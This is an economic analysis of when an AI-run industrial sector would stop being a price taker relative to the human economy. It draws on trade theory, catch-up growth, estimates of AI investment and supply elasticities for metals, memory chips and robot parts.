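# When an AI-directed industrial sector stops being small relative to the human world economy

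## Why being small matters to a fast-growing industrial sector

An industrial explosion is rapid, compounding growth in physical production, which could begin once machines can build more machines without human labour. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note from the organisation Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) doubt that any single robot will copy itself. They expect a set of factories that make parts for each other's machines and can reproduce only together.

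The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an analysis of American production data, traces one such chain. Furnaces turn iron ore, coal and electricity into steel. Other plants combine steel with electronics and plastics to make machinery, and builders use machinery, steel and concrete to put up a new factory. If some of the new machines are excavators, they can dig more ore, and the chain becomes a loop. At present people work at every link, and factories can't produce more people. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, sees this as the critical constraint on physical production. Extra factories are of little use without workers, so people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest goes on replacing worn-out equipment. Robots controlled by AI systems would remove this constraint, because the loop could produce them too.

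The AI-directed sector consists of the factories, mines, power plants, data centres and robots whose production AI systems plan and run. The outside economy is the rest of the world economy, which people run. The AI-directed sector would start very small. Binder points out that autonomous robots, and the machine tools for building more of them, are scarce today. But a small sector beside a very large economy can do things that a large sector cannot, and economists worked out most of the reasons long ago by studying countries.

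### Buying and selling at the world price

In trade theory, a small open economy trades with the rest of the world but is too small to change world prices, so economists call it a price taker. Whitney (2011), in the course handout *Trade for a small country*, gives the example of barley. If the world price is $4 a bushel, it stays at $4 however much the small country buys or sells. The foreign supply curve is a flat line at that price, which, according to Saylor Academy's trade textbook, means that foreign sellers will supply any quantity the small importer wants. This is an approximation, since a country that tried to buy all the world's barley would soon push up the price.

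The Open University's *Big versus Small Countries and the Terms of Trade* defines a country's size by its share of world trade in a particular commodity, rather than by its territory or population, so one country can be large in some markets and small in others. China supplies 34% of world trade in electronics, so a drop in its production is likely to raise electronics prices everywhere. But it imports so few carpets that its purchases barely affect the world price.

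Suppose an AI-directed sector is a price taker and makes 1,000 robots a year. It keeps 200 to staff its own new plants and sells 800 at $100,000 each. It spends the $80 million on the steel, chips, electricity and building work needed to double its capacity. Customers in the outside economy buy a million robots a year, so the sector's 800 have little effect on the price. The next year the sector makes 2,000 robots, keeps 400, sells 1,600 and has $160 million to spend. As long as prices don't change, doubling output doubles the sector's income, which lets it buy twice the inputs.

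If the same sector is cut off from trade, it has 800 robots it cannot use and no chips. Before it can grow, it has to build its own chip plants, steelworks and power stations in the right proportions. After that, the slowest of these to expand limits its growth. If every robot takes a fixed amount of electricity to make, and the sector can add only 10% a year to its power supply, robot production can also grow by only 10% a year. With trade, neither a shortage of inputs nor a lack of buyers had limited the sector, because it could exchange its robots for everything else it needed.

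By the same arithmetic, the advantage of being small can end abruptly. The first 800 robots are 0.08% of what outside customers buy. The share is still arguably small after five doublings, at 2.6%, but reaches 82% after ten. The sector would outgrow some input markets much sooner. If it spends $20 million in the first year on a precision gear, and world production of that gear is only $1 billion a year, it needs nearly a third of world production after four doublings and more than all of it after six.

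Ventura (2005), in *A Global View of Economic Growth*, makes a related point about the return on capital. A closed region that accumulates machines faster than workers gets less and less from each extra machine. A region that trades can shift into industries that use many machines and few workers, export their output and import other goods. Diminishing returns then become "global and not local", meaning that the return on the region's machines depends on the number of machines per worker worldwide, and the region's own stock matters only as part of the world total.

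In the simplest version of Ventura's model, the return on capital is proportional to (H/K)^(1−α), where K is the stock of capital, H is the stock of human capital (roughly, productive labour), and α is capital's share of income, about one-third. For a closed region, H and K are its own stocks, so doubling K cuts the return by 37%. For a trading region, they are the world's stocks. Doubling the region's capital then cuts the return by only 0.7% if it starts with 1% of the world's capital, and by 24% if it starts with half.

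The result holds in full only if regions do not differ too much in their mix of labour and machines. Ventura acknowledges that wages vary far too widely around the world for this condition to hold. A sector with almost no human workers looks like an extreme case of such a difference, unless its robots can do human workers' jobs and so count as labour.

### Catch-up growth as a precedent

The main historical evidence of how quickly an economy can expand under these conditions is catch-up growth, the fast growth of a poorer economy that adopts existing technology and trades with richer ones. *The Growth Report* counted 13 economies that had grown by an average of at least 7% a year for 25 years or more since 1950, almost doubling every decade. Several of the fastest were export-oriented economies in East Asia. Ventura (1997), in *Growth and Interdependence*, explained their growth by combining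 this kind of trade theory with a standard model of saving and investment.

South Korea gives some idea of what access to foreign machinery is worth. Cai, Ravikumar and Riezman (2014), in *The Quantitative Importance of Openness in Development*, modelled a country that moves its workers from traditional to modern production, and fitted the model to Korean growth from 1970 to 2007. They then reran it with the relative price of investment goods held at its 1969 level, before Korea opened up to imported machinery. Income per head reached only 80% of its actual 2007 level, and Korea took 12 more years to move the same share of its workers into modern production. Nearly all of the income gap came from slower accumulation of capital. The lost income is much smaller than Korea's total growth, but the experiment changes only the price of machinery. It assumes the same technical progress and no shortage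 of customers, so the 20% is better read as the value of cheaper machines than as the value of trade.

An early AI-directed sector would be in much the same position as Korea was, ordering chips, machine tools and construction from firms that already supply them. At first it would not even need many new factories, since, as Davidson and Hadshar note, owners could convert a growing share of existing plant to making robots. They add that the current price of a robot covers only something like rent on the factory. While the sector is small, it can put off the higher cost of building factories itself. Suppose manufacturers now spread the cost of a factory over ten years. A sector that doubles every year and has to build its own factories must recover that cost in one year, which makes this part of the robot's cost ten times as high.

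The sector would also have good reason to keep trading with the rest of the economy. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu rejected the idea of a separate AI economy on an island, because using existing supply chains and markets is much more efficient. *Dreams of Autarky* (Hanson 1999) had already made the general case. It argued that when regions of the world were isolated from one another, the smaller ones grew more slowly, and that futurists keep imagining factories and colonies far more self-sufficient than anyone would choose to build. This argument does not depend on Hanson's doubts about AI, which have aged badly.

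Catch-up growth is an imperfect comparison even for the early stage of an AI-directed sector. Patel asked whether China's growth over the past fifty years was in principle the same thing as growth from AI. Erdil answered that it was only partly the same. He said China accumulated capital and adopted new technology on a huge scale, but its labour force did not grow to match, whereas AI would multiply the workers along with the machines. In this respect, catch-up growth probably understates how fast an early AI-directed sector could grow.

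### Where the comparison fails

In a 2023 exchange with the economist Matt Clancy in *The Great Inflection*, Besiroglu cited double-digit growth in China, Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea as one reason to take seriously the idea that AI could make world output grow by about 20% a year. Clancy agreed that such episodes make another acceleration more believable, but replied that economists do not usually attribute them to a sudden influx of intelligence.

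Clancy's reply concerns what caused the growth, but the difference in scale seems at least as serious. Each of those economies could buy from and sell to the rest of the world, while the world as a whole has no outside supplier or customer. One country can make robots and import all its chips, but if every country tries this, there are no chips to import. In Ventura's model, trade spreads diminishing returns across the whole world but doesn't eliminate them. Differences in saving and education can then explain why one region outgrows another, while diminishing returns and the size of the market govern the growth of the world economy. The historical record is consistent with this. World income per head grew fastest between 1950 and 1973, at 2.93% a year, while some East Asian economies were growing several times as fast.

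So catch-up growth is decent evidence about an AI-directed sector while it makes up a small part of the world economy, but poor evidence once it makes up most of it, as a successful sector eventually would. Its growth need not stop as it becomes large. Binder holds that a fully automated sector needs neither human labour nor goods from the outside economy, and that it could go on compounding by using its own output to build more of itself. Its speed would then depend on how quickly its mines, power plants and factories can reproduce together, and Korea's experience provides almost no evidence about that.

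### Three changes that are easy to confuse

In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, investors divert some of the economy's output into an autonomous sector, which reinvests everything it makes and comes to dominate the economy once it is large enough. "Large enough" could refer to any of three events, each of which needs a different test. The following sections describe these tests in turn.

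The sector might begin to move prices one market at a time, and in some markets this could happen very early. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers at the beginning of the boom, making physical goods more expensive while the sector still produces little. The effect on the sector depends on its terms of trade, the price of what it sells divided by the price of what it buys. In an Open University example, apples cost $10 and bananas $2, so a country that exports apples gets five bananas for each apple. If apples rise to $12 and bananas to $6, it gets only two, even though apples now cost more. The same reasoning applies to robots and chips, and the sector is worse off still if its own sales push robot prices down.

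A second possibility is the self-supply point, when the sector's own reinvested output exceeds the seed investment it receives. Seed investment is the goods and services that the outside economy puts into the sector each year, expressed as a fraction of outside output. Suppose the outside economy produces $100 trillion a year and puts in 1%, or $1 trillion. If the sector reinvests everything it makes, it reaches the self-supply point when its own output passes $1 trillion a year. From then on, more than half of its new capacity comes from its own production. The self-supply point compares only totals, so a sector well past it could still import every advanced chip it uses, and a halt in those imports would stop the sector.

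Output parity, when the sector produces as much as the outside economy, comes much later. In the same example, it comes at $100 trillion, a hundred times the output at the self-supply point. That is between six and seven more doublings if the outside economy stays the same size. Output parity is the easiest of the three to picture but the least useful for judging how the sector can grow, because the sector would have stopped being a price taker in most markets long before reaching it.

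Parity comes last in any plausible case, but the sector can start to move prices either before or after it reaches self-supply. If the $1 trillion of seed investment goes mostly into machine tools, chips and construction, prices in those markets will jump well before the sector can match that sum from its own production. If the outside economy invests only 0.01% of its output, the sector reaches self-supply at $10 billion a year, when its purchases are still too small to change the price of steel or electricity.

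## Measuring how large the sector is

Judging when any of these events has happened requires measuring the sector's size, and the result depends heavily on the method. Economists have already measured a forerunner, the AI buildout of 2026, which consists mainly of data centres and the equipment inside them. It is less than 0.5% of one official total for world output and about 3% of world investment. It is not an AI-directed sector, because people plan, finance and build it.

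### What counts as inside

Whether a plant belongs to the AI-directed sector depends on who runs it, regardless of who owns it or buys its output. A tractor factory that AI systems run is in the sector even if people own it and farmers buy all the tractors, while a chip plant that people run is outside it even if every chip goes into an AI data centre. Many plants will be mixed for years, with AI systems scheduling the work and people doing the repairs. Counting a plant as outside the sector until it can run without people is strict, but it suits the question of whether the sector could keep going on its own.

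The boundary also determines what counts as trade. While people run the chip plants, every chip the sector uses is a purchase from outside. Once AI systems take over those plants, the same chips become internal transfers, so the sector's output rises and its purchases fall without any physical change. Suppose a sector that produces $100 billion a year takes over human-run plants that produce $50 billion. The sector has grown by 50%, but world output is the same. Measuring how fast machines can reproduce therefore requires separating the plants the sector built from those it took over.

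Estimates of the forerunner's size involve similar choices. The most quoted figure is capital spending by the hyperscalers, the few American companies that run the largest cloud data centres, at roughly $800 billion for 2026. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) points out that this figure omits private companies and companies outside the United States, and includes some spending that is unrelated to AI and some that goes into building abroad. Goldman's economists added the missing companies and subtracted what the hyperscalers were already spending in 2022. Where they could, they also removed financial leases, which can make the same hardware appear in two companies' accounts.

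The estimate is about $1 trillion of AI investment worldwide, including $581 billion in the United States. Two cross-checks, one using company profits and the other official investment and trade data, gave similar totals. The main weakness is the assumption that nearly all spending above the 2022 level is for AI, which is hard to verify.

Commonwealth Bank's *AI investment surge set to lift global economic growth and reshape trade* (2026) had reached nearly the same total in May by adding upstream industries to $740 billion of hyperscaler spending. This is sound if it adds only those industries' own investment, because a chipmaker's new plant is a separate asset from the servers that use its chips. Adding chip sales would count the chips twice, since the price of the servers already includes them.

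Other totals vary much more. *AI and the global economy*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin by Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), gives an industry figure of $500 billion. 陈 (2026), in *IMF：AI投资今年或超2万亿美元*, reported that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) thought the 2026 total might exceed $2 trillion. SwissCognitive's *Global Resilience and the $2.5 Trillion Promise* (2026) relays a forecast of $2.52 trillion from the research firm Gartner, but that covers all spending on AI, not just investment. If a bank pays for an AI service and the provider spends that money on servers, a total that includes both payments counts the money twice. The fivefold range probably reflects different definitions more than disagreement about how much companies are building. For new capacity, $1 trillion looks like the best-supported figure.

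### Spending, value added and physical output

GDP is the sum of value added, which is what each producer sells minus what it buys from other producers, so the companies that spend this $1 trillion do not themselves produce $1 trillion of goods. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion, and that computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of a typical campus's cost. Suppose an AI-directed builder buys $27 billion of equipment and $8 billion of other materials from outside, then sells the finished campus for $41 billion. Its value added is $6 billion, so counting the full price as its output would overstate that output nearly sevenfold.

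The same gap appears between countries. Commonwealth Bank's economists estimate that other economies will supply 58% of the US hyperscalers' AI capital spending. Goldman's figure for the United States is $581 billion, or 1.8% of US GDP. Applying the 58% to that sum, which can only be roughly right, leaves about $244 billion supplied by American producers, or less than 0.8% of GDP. Most of that goes to American builders and equipment makers, so the hyperscalers themselves produce far less than $244 billion.

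Comparing spending with GDP gives a sense of scale, but GDP measures value added and spending does not. Treating them as the same would be a serious error in a test for self-supply. If the outside economy puts $1 trillion a year into the sector and someone mistakes this for the sector's own output, the sector will seem to have reached the self-supply point immediately. Spending is still the right measure of pressure on suppliers, because the price of chips depends on how many the sector orders.

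National accounts measure value added imperfectly. Estevao (2026), in *AI Can Lift Global Growth*, notes that companies often book the cost of training a model as a current expense, so it doesn't appear as investment. Estevao concludes that GDP data can overstate AI's immediate contribution and understate its wider effect on productivity.

Binder measures physical output instead of GDP. Once machines make everything, including more machines, goods become "exponentially cheap", and the prices needed to convert output into GDP no longer provide a consistent measure. Suppose a sector doubles its production of robots every year while the price of a robot halves. Its sales stay the same, so its share of world sales never rises, yet after ten years it makes about a thousand times as many robots. Binder adds that military power, employment and material abundance all depend on how much gets built,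 regardless of price.

Rising prices are already distorting measurements of the forerunner in the opposite direction. Aldasoro and colleagues find that higher prices account for much of the recent rise in exports of AI-related goods, and memory chips are among the products in short supply. At Van Nieuwerburgh's figure of $41 billion a gigawatt, $1 trillion would build about 24 gigawatts of AI campuses. If the price of computing equipment doubled, the same money would build fewer than 15 gigawatts.

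Physical output is hard to total because tonnes of steel can't be added to numbers of chips. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* proposes energy production as the best single proxy, because producing anything takes energy. But energy is the slowest to grow of the industries that matter most. In the paper's model of a fully automated American economy, output of machinery and metals doubles within months, while output of utilities takes about four years at current rates of equipment use. Tracking only energy would therefore miss the start of the boom. It is probably safer to value output at the prices of one fixed year and to track energy and machinery separately. Fixed prices aren't neutral either, because relative prices would shift a great deal as the economy changed. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* warns against taking industries' shares in current dollars too literally for this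 reason.

### What to divide by

The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts world output in 2026 at $126.3 trillion at market exchange rates and $222.8 trillion at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for the lower cost of services such as haircuts in poorer countries. Market rates are the better choice for a sector that buys chips and turbines at world prices. At those rates, $1 trillion is 0.8% of world output. Goldman Sachs gives 0.9% and Commonwealth Bank 1%, probably because of rounding and different GDP estimates.

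World investment is a closer comparison, because the buildout competes mainly with other buyers of buildings and machines. The IMF expects world investment to be 25.9% of world output in 2026, or about $32.7 trillion. This figure is gross capital formation, which the World Bank's *Metadata Glossary* defines as including inventories and valuables as well as fixed investment. The buildout's share of fixed investment alone would therefore be a little higher than 3%.

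There seems to be no official world total for the output of capital goods, meaning the machines, structures and equipment used to produce other things, but American figures allow a rough estimate. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* puts private investment in the United States at about 18% of GDP, including 13% for physical capital. If physical capital investment were also 13% of GDP worldwide, it would total about $24 trillion a year. That total includes housing, which isn't a capital good in this sense, so the buildout's share of capital goods output is probably above 4%.

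| Denominator, 2026 | Size | $1 trillion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| World output at purchasing power parity | $222.8 trillion | 0.4% |
| World output at market exchange rates | $126.3 trillion | 0.8% |
| World investment, including inventories | $32.7 trillion | 3.1% |
| World physical capital, at the US proportion | about $24 trillion | about 4% |

The share rises further in narrower markets. Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, said in October that AI hardware and related products make up more than a tenth of world trade in goods, according to 央广网's *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026). That figure isn't directly comparable with the table, because it covers products that also have other uses, and a component that crosses three borders on its way into a server can count three times. Still, it gives better warning than the GDP share does that the buildout may already be large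 in some markets.

Two shares can also look contradictory because they have different denominators. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the American buildout will average 3.6% of US GDP a year over 2025–2032, while Goldman's figure for 2026 is 0.9% of world GDP. Dividing the hyperscalers' worldwide spending of $794 billion by US GDP gives about 2.5%, but this overstates their AI investment in the United States, because some of the money goes into data centres abroad and some has nothing to do with AI. Goldman puts AI investment in the United States at 1.8% of US GDP, even though its figure includes other companies.

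Totals that cover several years can mislead in a similar way. Van Nieuwerburgh's American buildout costs $10.3 trillion, nearly a third of US GDP in 2026, but that cost is spread over eight years.

### Why a share needs a growth rate

How soon a sector with 1% of world output becomes large depends on how fast it grows. At 7% a year, the minimum for the catch-up economies in *The Growth Report*, it would take about 63 years to reach 10% if the rest of the world grew at 3%. Binder calculates that a fully automated economy using 2017 American production methods could double its output roughly every year, or every 20 months if it reinvested only half.

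The timing is easiest to work out from the ratio of the sector's output to the output of the rest of the economy, at fixed prices. At a 1% share the ratio is 1 to 99, and at 10% it is 1 to 9, which is 11 times as high. If the sector doubles every year and the rest of the economy grows by 3%, the ratio rises by a factor of 2/1.03, or about 1.94, each year. Going from 1% to 10% then takes ln 11 / ln 1.94, or 3.6 years. Going from 10% to 50% requires a ninefold rise in the ratio, which takes another 3.3 years. With a 20-month doubling time, the sector grows by 52% a year and the ratio by 47%.

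| Sector's growth | From 1% to 10% | From 10% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 12 months | 3.6 years | 3.3 years |
| Doubles every 20 months | 6.2 years | 5.7 years |
| 7% a year | 63 years | 58 years |

The 3% growth rate used for the outside economy is close to the IMF's 3.1% forecast for world growth in 2026, reported in Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026). The exact rate makes little difference while the sector doubles every year. If the outside economy grew by 10% a year instead, the sector's rise from 1% to 10% would take 4.0 years.

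Spending on AI data centres, the forerunner of such a sector, shows why one year's growth rate is not enough to project future size. Figures from the fund manager Vanguard show hyperscaler capital spending rising 87%, from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026. Goldman Sachs estimates AI investment at 0.9% of world GDP, and two more years of growth at that pace would raise it to about 3%. But Goldman forecasts 1.4% in 2028, and the consensus in Vanguard's figures is that hyperscaler spending will level off at $1.1–1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. These forecasts may well be too low, and Goldman's strategists think the consensus for 2027 probably is. Even so, funding limits growth, because today's data centres do not build more data centres and their owners have to pay for each new one out of revenue or borrowing. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that five of the largest owners are on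 course to spend more than their combined operating cash flow in 2026, for the first time. A sector that built its own machines would escape much of this limit, so its growth could last much longer.

Fast growth also makes old data misleading. If a sector doubles every year and has 10% of world output, its share will be nearly 18% by the time a figure with a one-year delay is published. The most detailed American tables of what each industry buys from the others still cover 2017, and the Census Bureau runs the survey behind them only every five years. Such a sector would grow 32-fold between surveys.

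## Testing whether outside suppliers can keep up

An AI-directed sector that produces 1% of world output could be a minor buyer of steel but the largest buyer of some kinds of chip. Testing whether outside suppliers can keep up therefore means estimating, for each input separately, how much its price would rise if the sector bought more.

### The supply elasticity facing the sector

The supply elasticity facing the sector is the percentage by which its purchases of an input can rise for each 1% rise in the price. If the elasticity is 50, the sector hardly affects the price. If it is below 1, the price must rise by a larger percentage than the sector's purchases.

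Suppose the sector buys a share s of the world's output of a certain gear. If the price rises by 1%, suppliers make a% more gears and other customers buy b% fewer. Those customers hold a share 1 − s of the market, so their cutback frees (1 − s)b% of total output. The extra gears available to the sector, from new production and from other customers giving way, come to a + (1 − s)b percent of the market. Dividing by s converts this into a percentage of what the sector was already buying:

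supply elasticity facing the sector = (a + (1 − s)b) / s

In an illustrative market of 1,000 gears a month, with a = 0.2 and b = 0.3, suppliers make two more gears when the price rises by 1%. If the sector was buying 10 of the 1,000, other customers give up about three, so the sector gets about five extra gears, or about 50% more. If it was buying 500, suppliers still make only two more, and other customers, who buy less to begin with, give up 1.5. The sector then gets 3.5 extra gears, or 0.7% more.

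Other customers matter most when the sector is small. At a 1% share, the sector gets about 60% of its extra supply by outbidding them. Even if gear output were fixed (a = 0), the elasticity would still be about 30, so the sector could double its purchases. As the sector's share approaches 100%, fewer customers are left to outbid, and the elasticity falls toward a.

The quickest way to estimate the effect of doubling purchases is to divide 100% by the elasticity. This linear approximation works for small price changes. The last column of the table shows the solution when a and b are constant at every price.

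| Sector's share of purchases | Elasticity facing the sector | Price rise if purchases double, linear | Price rise if purchases double, constant a and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 2% | 2% |
| 10% | 4.7 | 21% | 24% |
| 25% | 1.7 | 59% | 82% |
| 50% | 0.7 | 143% | 312% |

The linear approximation breaks down when the sector already buys 50% of the gears. To double its purchases, it would have to buy as many gears as the whole market used to produce. With constant elasticities, the price would have to rise about fourfold. Production would rise by a third, and other customers would lose about a third of their gears. The fourfold figure is a guess, since elasticities estimated from ordinary price changes may not hold for such a large one.

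The threshold at which a sector stops being a price taker is partly a matter of choice. One workable rule is that a sector is a price taker if doubling its purchases would raise the price by less than 5%. This requires an elasticity of at least 20, which with these values means a share below about 2.5%.

A large sector also has a reason to stop buying before supplies run out. A single organisation running the whole sector would take into account that each extra order raises the price of all its other orders. One more gear would really cost it the market price multiplied by 1 + 1/E, where E is the elasticity of supply facing the sector. That is 1.02 times the price at a 1% share and 2.4 times the price at a 50% share. At a 50% share, making its own gears could therefore be worthwhile even if they cost twice the market price. Rival companies within the sector would each ignore most of this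 effect, and would probably go on buying for longer.

### Measured elasticities for metals

Mining has some of the best measurements because its records are so long. Boer, Pescatori and Stuermer (2022), in *Energy Transition Metals*, used annual data going back to 1879 for copper and 1900 for nickel. They used a statistical model to isolate the price rises caused by demand for one particular metal, because price rises with other causes, such as a strike that closes a mine, don't show how producers respond to demand. The last two columns below apply the formula to their estimates, keeping b at the illustrative 0.3.

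| Metal | Supply elasticity, same year | Supply elasticity, after 20 years | Facing a buyer with a 10% share, same year | Facing a buyer with a 10% share, after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 0.40 | 0.86 | 6.7 | 11 |
| Nickel | 0.70 | 1.44 | 9.7 | 17 |
| Cobalt | 0.33 | 0.86 | 6.0 | 11 |
| Lithium | 1.25 | 2.01 | 15 | 23 |

A second estimate, from *Estimating the price elasticity of critical mineral supply* (Vertier, Jacolin and colleagues, 2025), uses data on 318 mines in 43 countries from 2000 to 2019. When demand pushed up the price of a mineral by 1%, a mine's output of it rose by about 0.5% on average over the next five years. The response was weaker for by-products, whose output depended more on the price of the mine's main mineral than on their own price. A sector that needed a by-product metal therefore could not count on a high price to bring out much more of it.

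So 0.2 looks too low for these metals. With copper's same-year figure, a buyer could reach a share of about 3.4% before doubling its purchases would raise the price by 5%. For memory chips in 2026, 0.2 was too high.

### Memory chips in 2026

The buildout of AI data centres amounts to less than 1% of world output, but it now dominates the market for memory chips. The two main kinds are DRAM, which holds the data a processor is working on, and flash memory (NAND), which keeps data when the power is off. The market research firm IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take up about half of the available capacity for both (Gangwar 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*). The contract price of one standard DRAM chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand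 for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year surge*.

Production rose very little in response. Choi (2026), in *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record*, reports flash memory figures from Counterpoint Research, another market research firm. Third-quarter revenue was about five times as high as a year earlier, but chipmakers shipped only 14% more bits, so the average price per bit rose about 4.4-fold. If supply is a constant power of price, its elasticity is ln 1.14 / ln 4.4, or about 0.09.

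This figure is rough. Sales shifted towards expensive drives for data centres, which exaggerates the price rise and makes the elasticity look too low. But chipmakers normally fit more bits onto each chip every year, so some of the 14% would have come without any price rise, which makes the elasticity look too high.

DRAM gives a similar result. Its revenue rose 369% over the same year, and SemiMedia reports a Counterpoint forecast that output would grow about 24% in 2026. If shipments grew that much, the price per bit rose 3.8-fold and the elasticity was about 0.16.

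Sales of phones and computers give a rough idea of how much other customers cut their memory purchases as prices rose. IDC expects shipments of both to fall by about 14% in 2026. Memory prices rose roughly fourfold, which implies that b is only about 0.1. The true value is probably somewhat higher, because manufacturers also cut the memory in each device. TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* describes customers switching to smaller modules to save money. On the other hand, memory prices did not cause the whole fall in phone sales. In May, IDC (2026) called the shortage the dominant cause but said the war between the United States and Iran had also raised costs.

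With a between 0.1 and 0.16, b between 0.1 and 0.2, and s at one-half, the formula gives an elasticity of 0.3 to 0.5. AI companies that want 10% more memory would therefore have to raise the price by roughly 20% to 33%. With the same values of a and b, a buyer would need to keep its share below 1% or 2% to pass the 5% rule, and the AI buildout's share is far above that.

The falls in shipments also show that buyers of cheap phones drop out of the market first. IDC expects shipments of phones priced below $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. It expects shipments of Android phones to drop by 15.8% in 2027, but Apple's by only 2.8%. This suggests that b shrinks as a shortage continues, because the remaining customers are richer and harder to outbid.

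Much of the pressure is on ordinary memory rather than the high-bandwidth memory attached to AI processors. Revenue from DDR, the type used in servers and desktop computers, rose by 500% in a year, while revenue from high-bandwidth memory nearly doubled, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). Counterpoint attributes this to AI agents, which rely heavily on general-purpose processors that need a lot of ordinary memory. Data centres used to have four AI processors for each general-purpose one, and now have two.

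The sector's share, s, should therefore be measured across everything that suppliers can make with the same scarce equipment. AI companies presumably buy nearly all high-bandwidth memory, so the sector's share of that market alone is close to 100%. But chipmakers can divert factory capacity from ordinary memory, which makes the supply of high-bandwidth memory more elastic and spreads the shortage to phones and laptops.

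### Gears and cameras for robots

An early AI-directed sector would also need parts for robots. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study published by the research organisation Epoch AI, compares world production of each component with the number used in one robot. It estimates that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

The scarcest parts are high-precision reducers, gears that convert a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The humanoid in the study uses six planetary reducers, for joints such as the thighs, and four cycloidal reducers, for joints such as the elbows. Factories worldwide make about three million planetary and two million cycloidal reducers a year. That is enough of each type for 500,000 humanoids a year, if none go to other products.

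| Component | Humanoids a year that existing output could supply | Share of output needed for 1 million humanoids |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary or cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 200% |
| Strain wave reducers, used in wrists and fingers | 1 million | 100% |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million | 80% |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | 67% |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 22% |
| Cameras | over 1 billion | less than 0.1% |

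The figures for sensors, screws and motors are probably too low, because public data on their production is scarce. Cameras are clearly not a constraint, since the world makes about seven billion a year. If the sector buys 0.1% of them, the illustrative elasticities of 0.2 and 0.3 put the elasticity facing the sector at 500, so doubling its purchases would raise the price by about 0.2%. Bearings and batteries are plentiful too.

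The same calculation gives a very different result for reducers. The humanoids built in 2025 needed about 3.2% of the world's planetary reducers, already above the 2.5% limit from the 5% rule. After four doublings, to 256,000 a year, humanoids would need just over half of existing reducer output. Manufacturers also built about 81,000 four-legged robots in 2025, and by the study's parts list these needed another 11% of planetary reducers. A sector that made both kinds would start with a share of about 14%.

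More capable hands could make the shortage worse. Tesla's current Optimus robot has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and Denain and Rivière think such designs could triple the number of reducers per robot, or more. They also point out that warehouses and light manufacturing may not need such hands, and that better software has often made up for simple grippers. A sector can avoid some shortages by changing its designs, and calculations from a fixed parts list don't account for this.

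Reducer production can also grow. Reducers need only micrometre precision, whereas chips need nanometre precision, and they can be made without clean rooms. Given suppliers' existing plans, Denain and Rivière consider a doubling of output by 2028 and a quadrupling by 2030 reasonable minimums. They think output could rise 10- to 30-fold if demand for robots suddenly surged, which would be enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

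Robot makers would need new factories as well. Building one in China takes 6 to 9 months at best and more usually 10 to 12. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in 8 months. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, but converting an American car plant takes only 6 to 10 months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet of factory space, as much as 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Denain and Rivière estimate that these plants would need about 40,000 people to build them and between 40,000 and 120,000 to run them. Both numbers are small beside the world's workforce, so the time needed to build the factories looks like a bigger obstacle than the labour.

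### Why a fast-growing sector outruns its suppliers

When a price rises, suppliers can first run their existing plants harder. Adding equipment takes longer, and building a new plant takes longer still. Suppliers also have to believe that demand will last before they build a factory, because it takes years to pay for itself. In 2026, for example, memory makers expanded mainly by upgrading their production processes, and Counterpoint expects most of the major new factories to start production only in 2028.

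In the metals data, the response of copper output roughly doubles between the first year and the twentieth. But a sector that doubles every year would grow about a millionfold in 20 years. The table shows how much the sector would grow during some typical waits.

| New capacity | Wait | Growth of a sector that doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| Robot factory in China, at best | 6–9 months | 1.4 to 1.7 times |
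| Converted American car plant | 6–10 months | 1.4 to 1.8 times |
| New factory in most Western countries | 2 years or more | at least 4 times |
| New mine, from discovery | 10–20 years | 1,000 to 1 million times |

For comparison, China drove up the prices of many raw materials in the 2000s while its economy grew by only about 10% a year.

A long wait does little harm while the sector's share is small. Suppose humanoid production doubles every year from 16,000 in 2025, and reducer output grows at the minimum rate, doubling by 2028 and quadrupling by 2030. Humanoids would then need about 13% of planetary reducers in 2028 and 26% in 2030. Reducers would become more expensive, but there would be enough of them. If humanoid production instead doubled every six months, as it has recently, humanoids would need every planetary reducer in the world during 2028. Denain and Rivière doubt that this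 pace will last, because production is still tiny and customers buy most humanoids for research or marketing.

If the sector's purchases of an input double every year and suppliers' output doubles every two years, the sector's share of that output doubles every two years. Once the sector buys nearly everything, its purchases can double again only if total output doubles too. Each doubling of copper output would require the price to rise 5.7-fold at the same-year elasticity of 0.40, or 2.2-fold at the 20-year elasticity of 0.86. These calculations extrapolate far beyond the data, but even if they are wrong by a wide margin, a sector that doubled every year could not rely on human-run mines for long.

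The main evidence that outside suppliers could keep up comes from wartime production. Among the cases that Denain and Rivière collected, American production of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War, and tank production about 4.5-fold. So industries run by people can more than double their output each year for several years running. But governments achieved this partly by ordering car factories to make weapons. In terms of the formula, they forced other customers to give way, whereas a sector without that power would have to outbid those customers.

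The robot forecasts also assume that ordinary human managers and workers run the expansion. AI systems could plan it better, and robots could help build the factories, so outside suppliers might respond faster than they have in the past. That help would come mostly after the first waves of robots were at work, so it would not shorten the initial wait for reducers.

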